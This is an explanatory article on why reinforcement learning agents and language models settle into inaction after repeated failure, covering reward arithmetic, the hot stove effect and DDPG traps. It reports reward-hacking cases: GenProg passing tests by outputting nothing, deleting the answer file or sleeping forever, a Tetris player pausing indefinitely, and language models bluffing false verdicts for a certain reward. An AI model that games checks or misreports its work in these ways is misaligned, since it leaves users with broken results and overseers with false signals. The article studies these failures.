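# Why learning agents fall into inaction after sustained failure

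## What does it mean for a learning agent to do nothing?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Sometimes the agent learns to stop trying. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents in a maze with an invisible path and gave them a small penalty for every wrong step. The agents soon began to stay on the squares that carried no penalty, wandering among them until time ran out. They never reached the goal, although its reward would have far outweighed the penalties for the wrong steps.

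Passivity here means any behaviour that avoids attempting the task, including doing nothing. It occurs in robots, game-playing programs and language models, and its causes differ. Doing nothing may be the best response to the reward, or it may be a poor response that learning got stuck on. The agent may also have stopped learning because its failures no longer give it any information.

### The learning loop

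The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, say 65°F, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is +1 if the room is then within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The agent observes the state, picks an action, receives the reward, adjusts its policy slightly, and repeats this many times. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In most modern systems it is a neural network.

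A no-op is an action that changes nothing, such as waiting. It can be the right choice. On a mild day, for example, the best thermostat policy may never turn on the heater.

Training aims at the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent will decline any step that brings an immediate penalty, whatever rewards would follow. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps following its current policy. Agents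 rarely know true values, so they work with estimates.

The agent can only form those estimates from what it has tried, so it needs to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best at the moment in case they turn out better than expected. A common method is to pick the best-looking action most of the time and a random one the rest of the time. This works well when rewards follow almost every action, but badly when the reward is sparse, meaning zero except on success or at a few rare points, because a random walk may never reach the reward.

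### Two ways of learning

Inaction looks a bit different in the two families of methods relevant here. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes them by how they represent the policy. Value-based methods estimate the value of each action and leave the policy implicit, with the agent taking the action that has the highest estimate. Policy optimization methods represent the policy directly and change its parameters to increase the return.

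The standard example of value learning is Q-learning. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, and after each step it moves that number part of the way toward what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference is added to the estimate. Suppose α is 0.3, γ is 0.95 and all estimates start at zero. When the agent reaches a goal with a reward of 10, the episode ends and the estimate for that last move rises from 0 to 3. On a later visit, the move leading up to it, which has a reward of −0.1, gets the estimate 0.3 × (−0.1 + 0.95 × 3), or about 0.83. The value of the goal spreads backward toward the start by roughly one square per visit. If the agent never reaches the goal, every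 estimate along the route reflects only the penalties for moving.

Policy-gradient learning, the main form of policy optimization in this field, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, without a table of action values. The agent makes a complete attempt at the task, called a rollout. The rollout's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, often the agent's average reward. If the average is 0.2, a rollout that earns 1 has an advantage of +0.8 and one that earns 0 has an advantage of −0.2. The update makes the actions in the first rollout more likely and those in the second less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

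When an agent is bad at its task, its baseline is low, so doing nothing can score above it. If an agent averages −0.5 and standing still scores 0, training will push it towards standing still, even if the task is worth +1 to an agent that can do it. When every attempt scores exactly the baseline, every advantage is zero and the task reward doesn't change the policy. This happens when a method scores a group of attempts only against each other and all of them fail.

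### Policy entropy

How much an agent still explores depends on how widely its policy spreads its bets. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the available actions, p is the probability of each, and the logarithms are natural. With four actions, a policy that gives each one 25% has H = 4 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.386, the maximum for four actions. A policy that gives one action 97% and the other three 1% each has H = 0.030 + 0.138 = 0.168, about an eighth as much. A policy with H = 0 always takes the same action.

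Suppose success takes five particular actions in a row, none of them the action the policy currently makes most likely. The uniform policy produces that sequence about once in a thousand tries, and the 97% policy about once in ten billion. So a low-entropy policy concentrated on the wrong action can be stuck in practice, even though no action has a probability of zero.

But low entropy doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a policy that puts 97% of its probability on the *right* action has the same entropy, 0.168. Agents can also be in trouble when their entropy is high. Malegaonkar and colleagues' maze agents kept choosing quite randomly, but only among squares where nothing could happen to them.

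### What passivity looks like

The simplest form of inaction is waiting. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a two-legged robot learning to get through a maze, with a penalty of 0.5 for touching a wall. A robot that stands still never touches a wall, so the designers added a bonus of 0.02 per step for moving forward faster than five centimetres a second. They also kept the wall penalty moderate, because a harsher one led the agent to avoid walls entirely and never learn to go through gaps.

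Staying somewhere harmless is similar to waiting. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the agent receives a small penalty for using the motor. According to *PC-MLP* (2021), an agent that explores too little settles on keeping this penalty low and hardly leaves the area where it started.

Language models have other ways of not trying. One is abstention, or declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". The model in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) earns +1 for a right answer, loses a fixed amount for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. If it starts out answering nearly everything and loses points on average, it drifts toward answering nothing. Another is quitting early, which engineers sometimes want. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an action that immediately ends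 the model's text for a fixed reward of at most 1, and adjusting that reward controls how often the model quits.

Another form of inaction is the empty template, where the agent gives the same stock output whatever the prompt. It is easy to miss because the output may be fluent and in the right format. In general, lack of activity is a poor test for inaction, since an agent can be very busy and still avoid the task.

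### Best answer, trap or stall

The same passive behaviour can come from opposite causes. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this unusually clearly in a grid of 25 squares. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10. A pit four steps from the start ends the episode. Each ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The pit normally carries a penalty too, but when Jueng changed it to a positive reward, agents trained by Q-learning ran into the pit. This is early-quitting passivity, in which the agent ends the episode instead of pursuing the goal.

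In the first case, the pit gives a reward of 20. After discounting and step penalties, the pit is worth 16.86 from the start state. The goal is worth only 6.38, because discounting reduces its 10 points to 6.98 and the step penalties subtract another 0.60. The best available policy is to jump into the pit. The agents learned this policy in all ten training runs, so the learning worked, though the designer may hate the result. This is optimal inaction, meaning passivity that earns the highest return available under the reward as written.

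When the pit's reward is set to 5, the goal is still worth more to the agent, at 6.38 against 4.00 for the pit. The agents jumped into the pit anyway, again in all ten runs. The pit is closer, and falling in ends the episode before the agent can find the goal, so the goal's reward rarely enters the agent's estimates. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy in a problem like this only with unlimited exploration, and these agents had 600 episodes. This is suboptimal inaction, meaning that the agents learned to be passive although acting would earn more reward.

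Watching an agent do nothing doesn't reveal whether inaction is the best policy under its reward or whether it failed to learn a better one. Jueng reports first misreading the 5-point case as an agent exploiting a bad reward. Computing the best policy exactly and comparing it with the agent's settled the question, and put the switching point at a pit reward of 7.774. That calculation is easy with 25 squares but infeasible for a walking robot or a language model. In those settings, researchers can usually only look for another policy that earns more under the same reward. Finding one proves the passive policy suboptimal, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is optimal.

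Stalled learning is different because the term describes the learning process and leaves open what the agent is doing. The policy stops improving because failures carry no information. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) illustrates the problem with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player moves between rooms and gets a reward only for finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that explores at random almost never gets that far. When every attempt scores zero, the agent can't learn from the scores which attempts came closer, though it may be running and jumping the whole time.

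The categories can overlap. The maze agents were in a trap, because acting would have brought more reward than doing nothing. They had also stalled, because in 20 million steps they never reached the reward that could have ended their inaction.

### Giving up without learning anything

Everything so far happens during training, while the policy is changing. A language model can also give up partway through a task, while its weights (the network's stored parameters) are fixed. What it does depends on the text it is given, and when it works as an agent, that text gets worse as the record of its own failed attempts grows.

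*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted an agent as repeating itself when it made the same tool call with the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns. One model did this in 12.4% of its samples. Giving up outright was more common, and it often came just after one of these loops. In one case the agent got stuck repeatedly announcing that it was giving up. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models also tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail, and attributes this partly to pasting the failed call back into the transcript. Starting a fresh conversation removes that cause, but it would not help the agents in the pit.

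### Why the cause matters

Each of these cases needs a different fix, and choosing the wrong one can waste a lot of effort. If the pit gives 20 points, more exploration will only confirm that it is the best place to go, so an engineer has to change the reward. If it gives 5, the agent needs to reach the goal often enough for the goal's value to spread back to the start. Even tripling the goal's reward could change nothing here, because an agent that never reaches the goal never learns what the reward is. A stalled agent needs attempts that differ in score, which might mean easier tasks or rewards for partial progress, though Aubret and colleagues warn that hand-built intermediate rewards often introduce unexpected errors. When an agent gives up mid-task, engineers should read the transcript first, as retraining may be unnecessary.

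## When is doing nothing the best policy under the reward given?

Doing nothing is the best policy when every way of acting earns less reward on average. For simple tasks, a line or two of arithmetic is enough to check this.

### A single attempt

Suppose an agent can try a task once. Success pays 1, failure costs L, and doing nothing pays 0. If the agent succeeds with probability p, trying earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when

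p > L / (1 + L)

If the penalty for failure equals the reward for success (L = 1), the agent should try when it succeeds more than 50% of the time. At L = 3 it needs a success rate above 75%, and at L = 9 above 90%. So an agent that succeeds 80% of the time should try at L = 3, where it gains 0.2 points per attempt on average, and do nothing at L = 9, where it would lose 1 point per attempt on average.

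Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, call this Chow's rule and rearrange it to find the largest penalty, L = p/(1 − p), at which a language model should still answer a question. For a model that is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), that penalty is about 2.3.

If the agent receives a reward of u for doing nothing, the threshold also changes, to (L + u)/(1 + L). At L = 1, a reward of 0.2 for doing nothing raises the success rate the agent needs from 0.50 to 0.60.

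### Longer tasks

Now suppose an attempt takes T steps, each step costs c, and success pays R at the end. Waiting is free, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. With the discount factor γ, acting earns

pγᵀR − c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The first term is the discounted reward times the chance of getting it, and the second is the discounted sum of the step costs. Acting is worthwhile only if the first is larger. For R = 10, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the numbers are:

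| Steps to the goal | Discounted reward | Discounted costs | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.04 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 7.78 | 2.22 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 6.05 | 3.95 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 6.34 | none is enough |

On a 100-step task, an agent that was certain to succeed would still lose 2.68 points by trying. For such an agent, trying is worthwhile only if the task takes 68 steps or fewer. Much of this is due to discounting, which shrinks the late reward more than the early costs. Without discounting, the 50-step task would need a success rate of only 0.50.

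Long tasks are also harder to complete. A policy that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time, just short of the 65% needed here.

### Today's skill and tomorrow's

If an agent's skill never changed, a run of failures would be a good reason to stop. An agent that starts with no idea of its success rate and then fails ten times in a row should estimate that rate at about 8%. Trying again then makes sense only if the penalty for failure is less than an eleventh of the reward for success.

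In the formulas, p is the success rate of the agent's *current* policy, which learning can change. At L = 3, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time loses 0.6 points per attempt on average, so training pushes it toward doing nothing. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time gains 0.6 points on average under the same reward. Giving up is therefore optimal if chance limits every possible policy to 60%, but suboptimal if practice could bring the agent to 90%, even though giving up still beats anything the agent can do now. Sustained failure is good evidence about the agent's current success rate but much weaker evidence about what it could learn.

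Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments show the effect of skill under a fixed reward. They trained small language models on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. When it doesn't follow, the model can earn a larger reward by showing this correctly, or a smaller but certain one by falsely claiming that it does. This bluff plays the same role as doing nothing because it earns a fixed reward and avoids the hard part of the task. In one set of runs, attempting the honest answer was worthwhile only above a success rate of about 0.72. A model that started at 0.66 ended up giving the honest verdict on 20–47% of these puzzles. After extra training raised its success rate to 0.77, the same model ended at 78–82%. The extra training also changed how the model handled the other puzzles, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

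An agent that starts below the threshold can also recover if its success rate rises fast enough. In another set of runs, the model started with a success rate of 0.77, below the threshold of about 0.81. Honest answers became rarer at first, but the remaining attempts got better, and all four runs recovered as the success rate reached 0.86 or 0.87. In a control condition, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so that improvement did not increase the reward. Every control run below the threshold collapsed.

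### Rewards for staying upright

Designers of walking robots often include a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every time step on which the robot hasn't fallen over. In Humanoid, a standard simulated task, the bonus is 5 points per time step and an episode lasts up to 1,000 time steps. A robot that stands still for the whole episode earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that training produced robots that did this. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) describes the same behaviour in a later version of Humanoid. In both cases the researchers subtracted the bonus during training.

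A version of the break-even rule shows when a robot earns more by standing still than by trying to walk. Suppose it gets b points for each step it stays upright, plus v points if it is walking, and a fall ends the episode. To match a robot that stands still throughout, a walking robot has to stay up for a share b/(b + v) of the episode. If v is 1, that is 833 steps of a 1,000-step episode when b is 5, and 500 when b is 1. In either case, a beginner that falls after 100 steps would earn far more by standing still.

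Removing the bonus can make the learned policy worse. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a simulated two-legged walker and scored the policies without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did best. With no bonus, a basic gait was too hard to find, and when the bonus was too large, the agent collected it and neglected the rest of the reward.

### Penalties for taking time

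Designers often give a small penalty per step to make an agent hurry. If the penalty also applies to waiting, an agent that stands still keeps losing reward, but it may be able to stop the losses by ending the episode. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties for wandering forever add up to 10. An agent that can't find the goal does better to jump straight into a pit that ends the episode with a penalty of 5 than to wander for 69 steps or more.

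*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, reduces the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. The best policy is to end the episode at once in the version where every reward is −1, and to stay until time runs out in the version where every reward is +1.

The sign of the reward can be accidental. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's examples, and its reward comes from a second network that scores how closely its behaviour resembles the expert's. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), always-positive reward functions encourage the agent to prolong episodes, and always-negative ones encourage it to end them. Much of this bias comes from software that assigns zero value to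 everything after an episode ends, which is better than continuing if every further step has a negative reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that ending it is attractive only if the expert would have done so.

This bias can be hard to spot because it sometimes helps. A learner that always quits early looks excellent on a task where the aim is to finish quickly. The paired tasks in *DERAIL* reveal the bias because the same learner does well on one and badly on the other.

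### The paused Tetris game

In 2013 Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games without a built-in definition of winning. Murphy first played each game briefly while a companion program recorded which values in the console's memory tended to go up. The playing program then simulated the results of many possible button presses and chose ones that made those values rise.

One game-playing program was terrible at Tetris. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. When the screen was full and the next piece was about to end the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

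Pausing was sensible at that point because every way of continuing led to a loss. But a better player would have cleared some lines and never reached that position, so the best action from the current state can still be part of a bad policy for the whole game. The program's measure of progress may also have favored pausing, since some values in memory, such as the position in the music, probably kept rising during a pause and would have counted as modest progress.

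The program didn't always stay paused. In *Bubble Bobble*, it once paused for about a thousand frames until one of its random simulated futures looked promising. It then resumed play and killed three monsters.

### Programs that pass tests by producing nothing

GenProg repairs faulty software by making random changes to the code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes a trial on a sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the program output nothing, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. In another case, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and the repaired program deleted the file and output nothing. GenProg also produced programs that slept forever, which kept their processor use below the limit.

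*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, reports that deleting the answer file also gave the other candidate programs perfect scores, although they were still broken.

These are unusually clear examples of optimal inaction because doing nothing earns a perfect score. A correct sorting program would only match the empty program's score, and the empty program is much easier to find.

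*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, 2015) found that 104 of the 110 GenProg patches that gave correct outputs on all the test inputs amounted to deleting part of what the program did. Many other reported patches gave incorrect outputs, and had passed because some tests checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. GenProg was then rerun, with corrected and stronger tests, on the bugs it had repaired incorrectly. These tests ruled out the passive solution without making the right one easier to find, and GenProg produced no patches.

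Weimer suggested that anyone writing tests ask, "Can the empty program pass it?" Weimer would ask the same about a program that loops forever and one that always crashes.

### Idle members of a team

In a team, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained pairs of agents on a single shared reward and found that one sometimes did the work while the other became what they called a "lazy agent". In their example, two soccer players are rewarded for the team's goals. Once one player is the better scorer, shots by the weaker player lower the team's results, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

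If the stronger player scores on 30% of shots and the weaker one on 10%, the team loses 0.2 goals on average each time the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the chance to the stronger one. Not shooting is the right choice for the weaker player at their current skill levels, but it also denies that player practice that might improve their shooting.

In other tasks, an idle agent clearly forgoes reward. In one task from Sunehag and colleagues, two agents carry objects across a maze, earning 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. The best joint policy keeps both moving in a cycle. When the maze had only one narrow corridor, some pairs still ended up with a lazy agent, but pairs that shared network weights avoided this.

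Language models can show similar behaviour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system in which one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and another carries out the steps. After training, the second agent often returned blanks or copied the plan, and the system's score on a set of maths problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

The lazy agent's inaction was suboptimal under the reward given. Zhang and colleagues trace it largely to the training formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn solution and a four-turn solution are both correct, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Solutions with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula reinforced their turns more strongly. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Checking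 the reward alone would not have revealed this cause.

Sometimes an agent does earn more by doing nothing to help its partner. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent can earn 0.35 by answering its own question, or forgo that reward and incur a fee to look up a hidden danger in its partner's task. In one experiment, the partner was scripted so that looking up the danger guaranteed a team reward of 1, of which the agent received only a share. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 in total by helping, so it comes out ahead only if its share is above 45%. At a share of 30%, helping leaves the team 0.55 better off and the helper 0.15 worse off.

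Malenfant described these payoffs to language models and varied the fee and the share. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would lower its net payoff by 0.05, and always helped when it would raise it by 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the calculated threshold. But Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where this lowered its own payoff, even though it answered questions about the payoffs correctly. Some of its explanations prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. An incentive to stay idle therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do so, at least when the model is given the payoffs in a prompt and hasn't trained on them.

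### How to tell whether inaction is optimal

Inaction is optimal if doing nothing earns more than the best active policy. Jueng calculated that policy's return exactly. When researchers can't do this, an upper and a lower estimate of the return are often enough to determine whether inaction is optimal.

The upper estimate assumes that the agent always succeeds and takes the shortest route. If acting still earns less than waiting, inaction is optimal and no amount of training will help. The 100-step task above fails this check, which requires no training runs. The lower estimate is the score that a hand-written controller, or an agent trained on a different reward, gets under the original reward.

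The Humanoid robots that stood still probably missed a better policy. The survival bonus makes standing still a good option for a robot that can't yet walk, but a robot that walked for all 1,000 steps would collect the same bonus plus a reward for moving forward. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* describes the standing policies as likely local optima, meaning that small changes make them worse although a better policy exists further away.

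## Why do agents settle into inaction when acting would pay more?

An agent quickly learns the reward for waiting, because it is the same every time. Attempts at something difficult have varying results, and the first few are likely to fail. If those failures make the agent stop trying, it never collects the results that would have corrected its low estimate of the reward for trying.

### The hot stove effect

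Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They wanted to explain why people and organisations so often seem to avoid risk and change. They showed that a learner can look this way without disliking either, just by repeating what worked and dropping what didn't.

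Suppose an action pays 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. It earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, while waiting earns 0. A greedy learner keeps a running average of the action's payoffs and quits for good once that average is negative. In 80% of cases, the first try fails and the learner quits immediately. The other 20% start with a payoff of 10, so it would take eleven straight failures to make them quit, and most never do. About 82% of learners eventually abandon the action, even though it earns 1.2 more per try than waiting on average.

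A learner that underrates an action stops taking it, so it never gets the results that would correct its estimate. If it overrates the action, it keeps acting and the results correct the error. It can't make a similar mistake about waiting, which always gives a reward of 0.

The effect is strongest for actions that rarely succeed but pay a lot when they do. An action that pays 1.75 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise also averages 1.2, but only 20% of learners would quit after the first try. Tasks with sparse rewards usually have rare, large payoffs.

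Patience reduces the problem. A learner that has to try the first action ten times before judging it will quit at that point only if all ten tries fail, which happens 11% of the time. More generally, Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or based on less reliable memory. But the learner also sticks with bad options for longer. If the action always paid −1, it would lose 10 points over the ten compulsory tries, instead of 1 after a single try.

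Most reinforcement learning agents never completely stop trying an option, because they take some actions at random. But *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the bias remains even if the learner keeps trying a disappointing option less often. In the paper's example, the payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but one more if it is negative. The final estimate averages −0.141 and is negative for 58.7% of learners.

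This happens because new samples dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. If the true average is 0 and the first two samples average +1, ten more samples bring the estimate down to about 0.17 on average. If the first two average −1, the one extra sample brings it up to only about −0.67 on average.

Denrell found that the effect partly persists in Bayesian learners, which start out knowing how payoffs are distributed and give small samples less weight. Their estimates are right on average, but when payoffs are normally distributed, most of these learners still underestimate the true average of the options they might face.

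The bias fades with enough samples, so random exploration should eventually correct it if a single random action can reveal the payoff. If success takes a long series of correct steps, an occasional random action does not amount to another attempt at the whole series.

### The invisible path

Malegaonkar and colleagues produced this kind of inaction in their invisible-path maze by changing only the reward. The agent can see its own position and the goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode but changes between episodes, so the agent has 128 steps to find it by trial and error, remembering what it has found.

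The researchers tested six network architectures, five with some form of memory and one without, and trained each ten times from different random starting points. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, the networks with memory succeeded in 14–20% of test episodes and the one without memory in 6%. Then they subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, and success fell to zero for all six.

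The penalty is small, at only 1 point per episode for an agent that makes nothing but wrong steps. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that it doesn't change the best policy's return, because wrong steps are avoidable. That is true for an agent that knows the path, but an agent that has to discover it will make some wrong steps.

Staying on safe squares was still clearly suboptimal. GatedDeltaNet, one of the architectures, reached the goal about 63% of the time when trained with an exploration bonus (extra reward for reaching new situations), and made about seven wrong steps per episode. That behaviour earns roughly 0.63 − 7/128 = 0.58 points before discounting and without the bonus, compared with 0 for staying safe.

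The training records show almost complete inaction. Over the last 80% of training, the median number of wrong steps per episode was zero, and episodes ran for the full 128 steps. The critic, a network that predicts the agent's return, had almost no error because inaction consistently produced a return of zero, which is easy to predict. Policy entropy stayed high, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

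Without a bonus, the agents never reached the goal, so they had no success to learn from. In the runs with a bonus for which Malegaonkar and colleagues report the timing, agents first succeeded within the first 10,000 of 20 million steps. The failure without a bonus fits the hot stove effect, since exploring the maze was penalized from the start and the agents stopped before it had ever led to success.

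### What ended the inaction

Malegaonkar and colleagues tried two exploration bonuses, E3B and NovelD, which reward the agent for seeing something new within an episode. With either bonus, the networks with memory started moving again. Success rose to 55–59% for the two best architectures and 13–31% for the other three. The network without memory stayed at 1% or below, which makes sense because it couldn't remember the parts of the path it had found.

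E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step, while NovelD's averaged only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus works by breaking the stagnation and doesn't need to outweigh the penalty.

These averages don't show whether the bonus outweighs the penalty on a particular step, though. NovelD gives a bonus only the first time an agent sees something in an episode, so relatively few steps receive one. If one step in ten did, for example, each bonus would be about three times the penalty for a wrong step. The bonus could then outweigh the penalty just when the agent was deciding whether to try a new square.

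### Rewards for the wrong thing

An agent can also give up exploring when there is no penalty. In another version of the maze, Malegaonkar and colleagues removed the penalty and gave the agent a reward of less than a thousandth of a point for going back to a square it had already visited. Collecting this reward forever would yield at most 0.16 points after discounting, against 1 point for reaching the goal. Success still fell to 2–7% for the networks with memory. Adding either exploration bonus brought it back to about the level that the same bonus produced without the reward for revisiting squares.

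Another version gave the agent 0.1 points for each step of progress along the part of the path it had already confirmed. The networks with memory then succeeded 26–75% of the time without any bonus. The two rewards were about equally frequent, but only this one rewarded something the agent needed to do. Adding E3B made four of the five networks with memory perform worse, apparently because the constant reward for novelty drew them away from a reward that was already guiding them well.

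### A maze where the penalty did little harm

In a second maze, the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/845 of a point per move and limited episodes to 845 steps. None of the networks with memory collapsed, and they succeeded 49–79% of the time, compared with 49–86% without the penalty.

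Malegaonkar and colleagues say this is because the second maze has no equivalent place to rest without penalty. But their appendix describes an action called "done" as a "zero-cost sanctuary", and an agent could have repeated that action until time ran out.

A better explanation is that success was easy. An agent that ignores the object and guesses at the junction is right half the time. Even a 50-move walk there would lose it only about 0.06 points, while the guess earns 0.5 on average, so trying is a net gain almost from the start. The small reward for revisiting squares, which ruined performance in the first maze, didn't cause a collapse in this one either.

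### When the agent finds the reward but can't use it

In the cases so far, the agent has lacked evidence that trying leads to reward. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) describes a different failure, in which the agent repeatedly finds the reward but still doesn't learn to get it.

DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) is an algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. It trains two networks, an actor that picks one action in each state and a critic that estimates the return from each possible action. Training nudges the actor's choice in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. During training, the agent adds some randomness to the actor's choices to explore.

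Matheron and colleagues tested it on a task that looks trivial. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and can move up to 0.1 to the left or right per step. Moving any distance left of 0 earns 1 point and ends the episode. Moving carries no penalty. In the main experiments, 10% of the agent's actions were random, so it had at least a 5% chance of succeeding on the first step of every episode. About 1% of training runs still failed after 100,000 steps, and in all of the failed runs the actor had learned to move right at full speed.

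The runs that failed got stuck in the following way:

1. Before the agent finds any reward, training already changes the actor. It drifts quickly to an extreme, and in about half of the runs that extreme is always going right.
2. Random actions find the reward, and the critic learns that stepping left past 0 is worth 1 point.
3. For any other action, the critic's estimate depends on what the actor would do next. The actor would go right and earn nothing, so the estimate is 0.
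4. The critic's estimates now look like a cliff, with 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Around the actor's own choice they are flat.
5. Because there is no slope to follow, the actor doesn't change. As long as the actor doesn't change, the critic's estimates are correct, so they don't change either.

At this point, even training on successful examples doesn't help the agent. After 20,000 steps, Matheron and colleagues replaced its exploration with the best possible behaviour, but the stuck runs did not recover.

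Success depended on how early the agent found the reward. In 63% of runs, the agent found it within the first 50 steps, and all of those runs succeeded. Of the runs that hadn't found it within 1,600 steps, 87% succeeded. When the agent finds the reward early, the actor is still close enough to the cliff for the critic's estimates to pull it back.

The trap is rarer than the steps above suggest because a neural network can't represent a perfectly sharp cliff. It usually produces a slope instead, which the actor can follow back to the reward. This is why half of the actors drifted the wrong way but only about 1% stayed there.

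Changing how the actor learns also removed the problem. In one version, Matheron and colleagues sampled 100 possible actions and moved the actor toward the one with the highest estimated value. They also tried Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm whose policy stays partly random. Both quickly reached a 100% success rate.

It is less clear how often this happens in harder tasks. The version with 100 sampled actions also beat DDPG on two simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards, but Matheron and colleagues note that other problems with DDPG could explain some of the difference.

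The stuck agent's learning has stalled, but the agent isn't passive in the ordinary sense, since it runs to the right until time is up. It has good evidence that its learning rule can't use, whereas the hot stove effect deprives a learner of such evidence.

### A car that learns to save energy

Continuous Mountain Car, in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, adds a penalty for effort. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives the reward as 100 points for reaching the goal, minus 0.1 × a² points per step, where a is the car's acceleration, between −1 and 1.

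Reaching the goal is always worth the effort, at least before discounting. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, an episode lasts at most 999 steps, so a car that used full power throughout would lose 99.9 points. If it reached the goal on the last step, it would still finish 0.1 points ahead of a car that never moved.

But until the car first reaches the goal, everything it experiences suggests that it should use less power. Halving the acceleration cuts the penalty by three quarters, and not moving removes it. Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, the documentation for an earlier version of the task, warns that an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough will learn that "it is better not to move".

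Colas and colleagues ran several methods for 1,000 trials each. The usual form of DDPG, which adds random noise to the agent's actions, reached the goal within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials. Adding the noise to the actor's network instead raised this to 42%. A search method that ignored the reward while exploring reached the goal in about 3,800 steps on average, often while its policies were still essentially random. The task is therefore quite easy for an agent that isn't trying to save energy.

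Part of the gap may come from differences in exploration rather than from the reward. The search method tried complete policies, which tend to push the car consistently, while noise on individual actions can partly cancel out. Noise on the network should also produce more consistent behaviour, but more than half of those trials still failed. Colas and colleagues blame the reward, which trains the agent to accelerate less before it has found the goal.

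### Frogger

In the arcade game Frogger, the player has to cross a road without getting hit by a car. In *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021), Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues trained an agent on a version that gave 400 points for reaching the other side, −20 for dying and nothing for anything else. The agent could choose to do nothing at any step.

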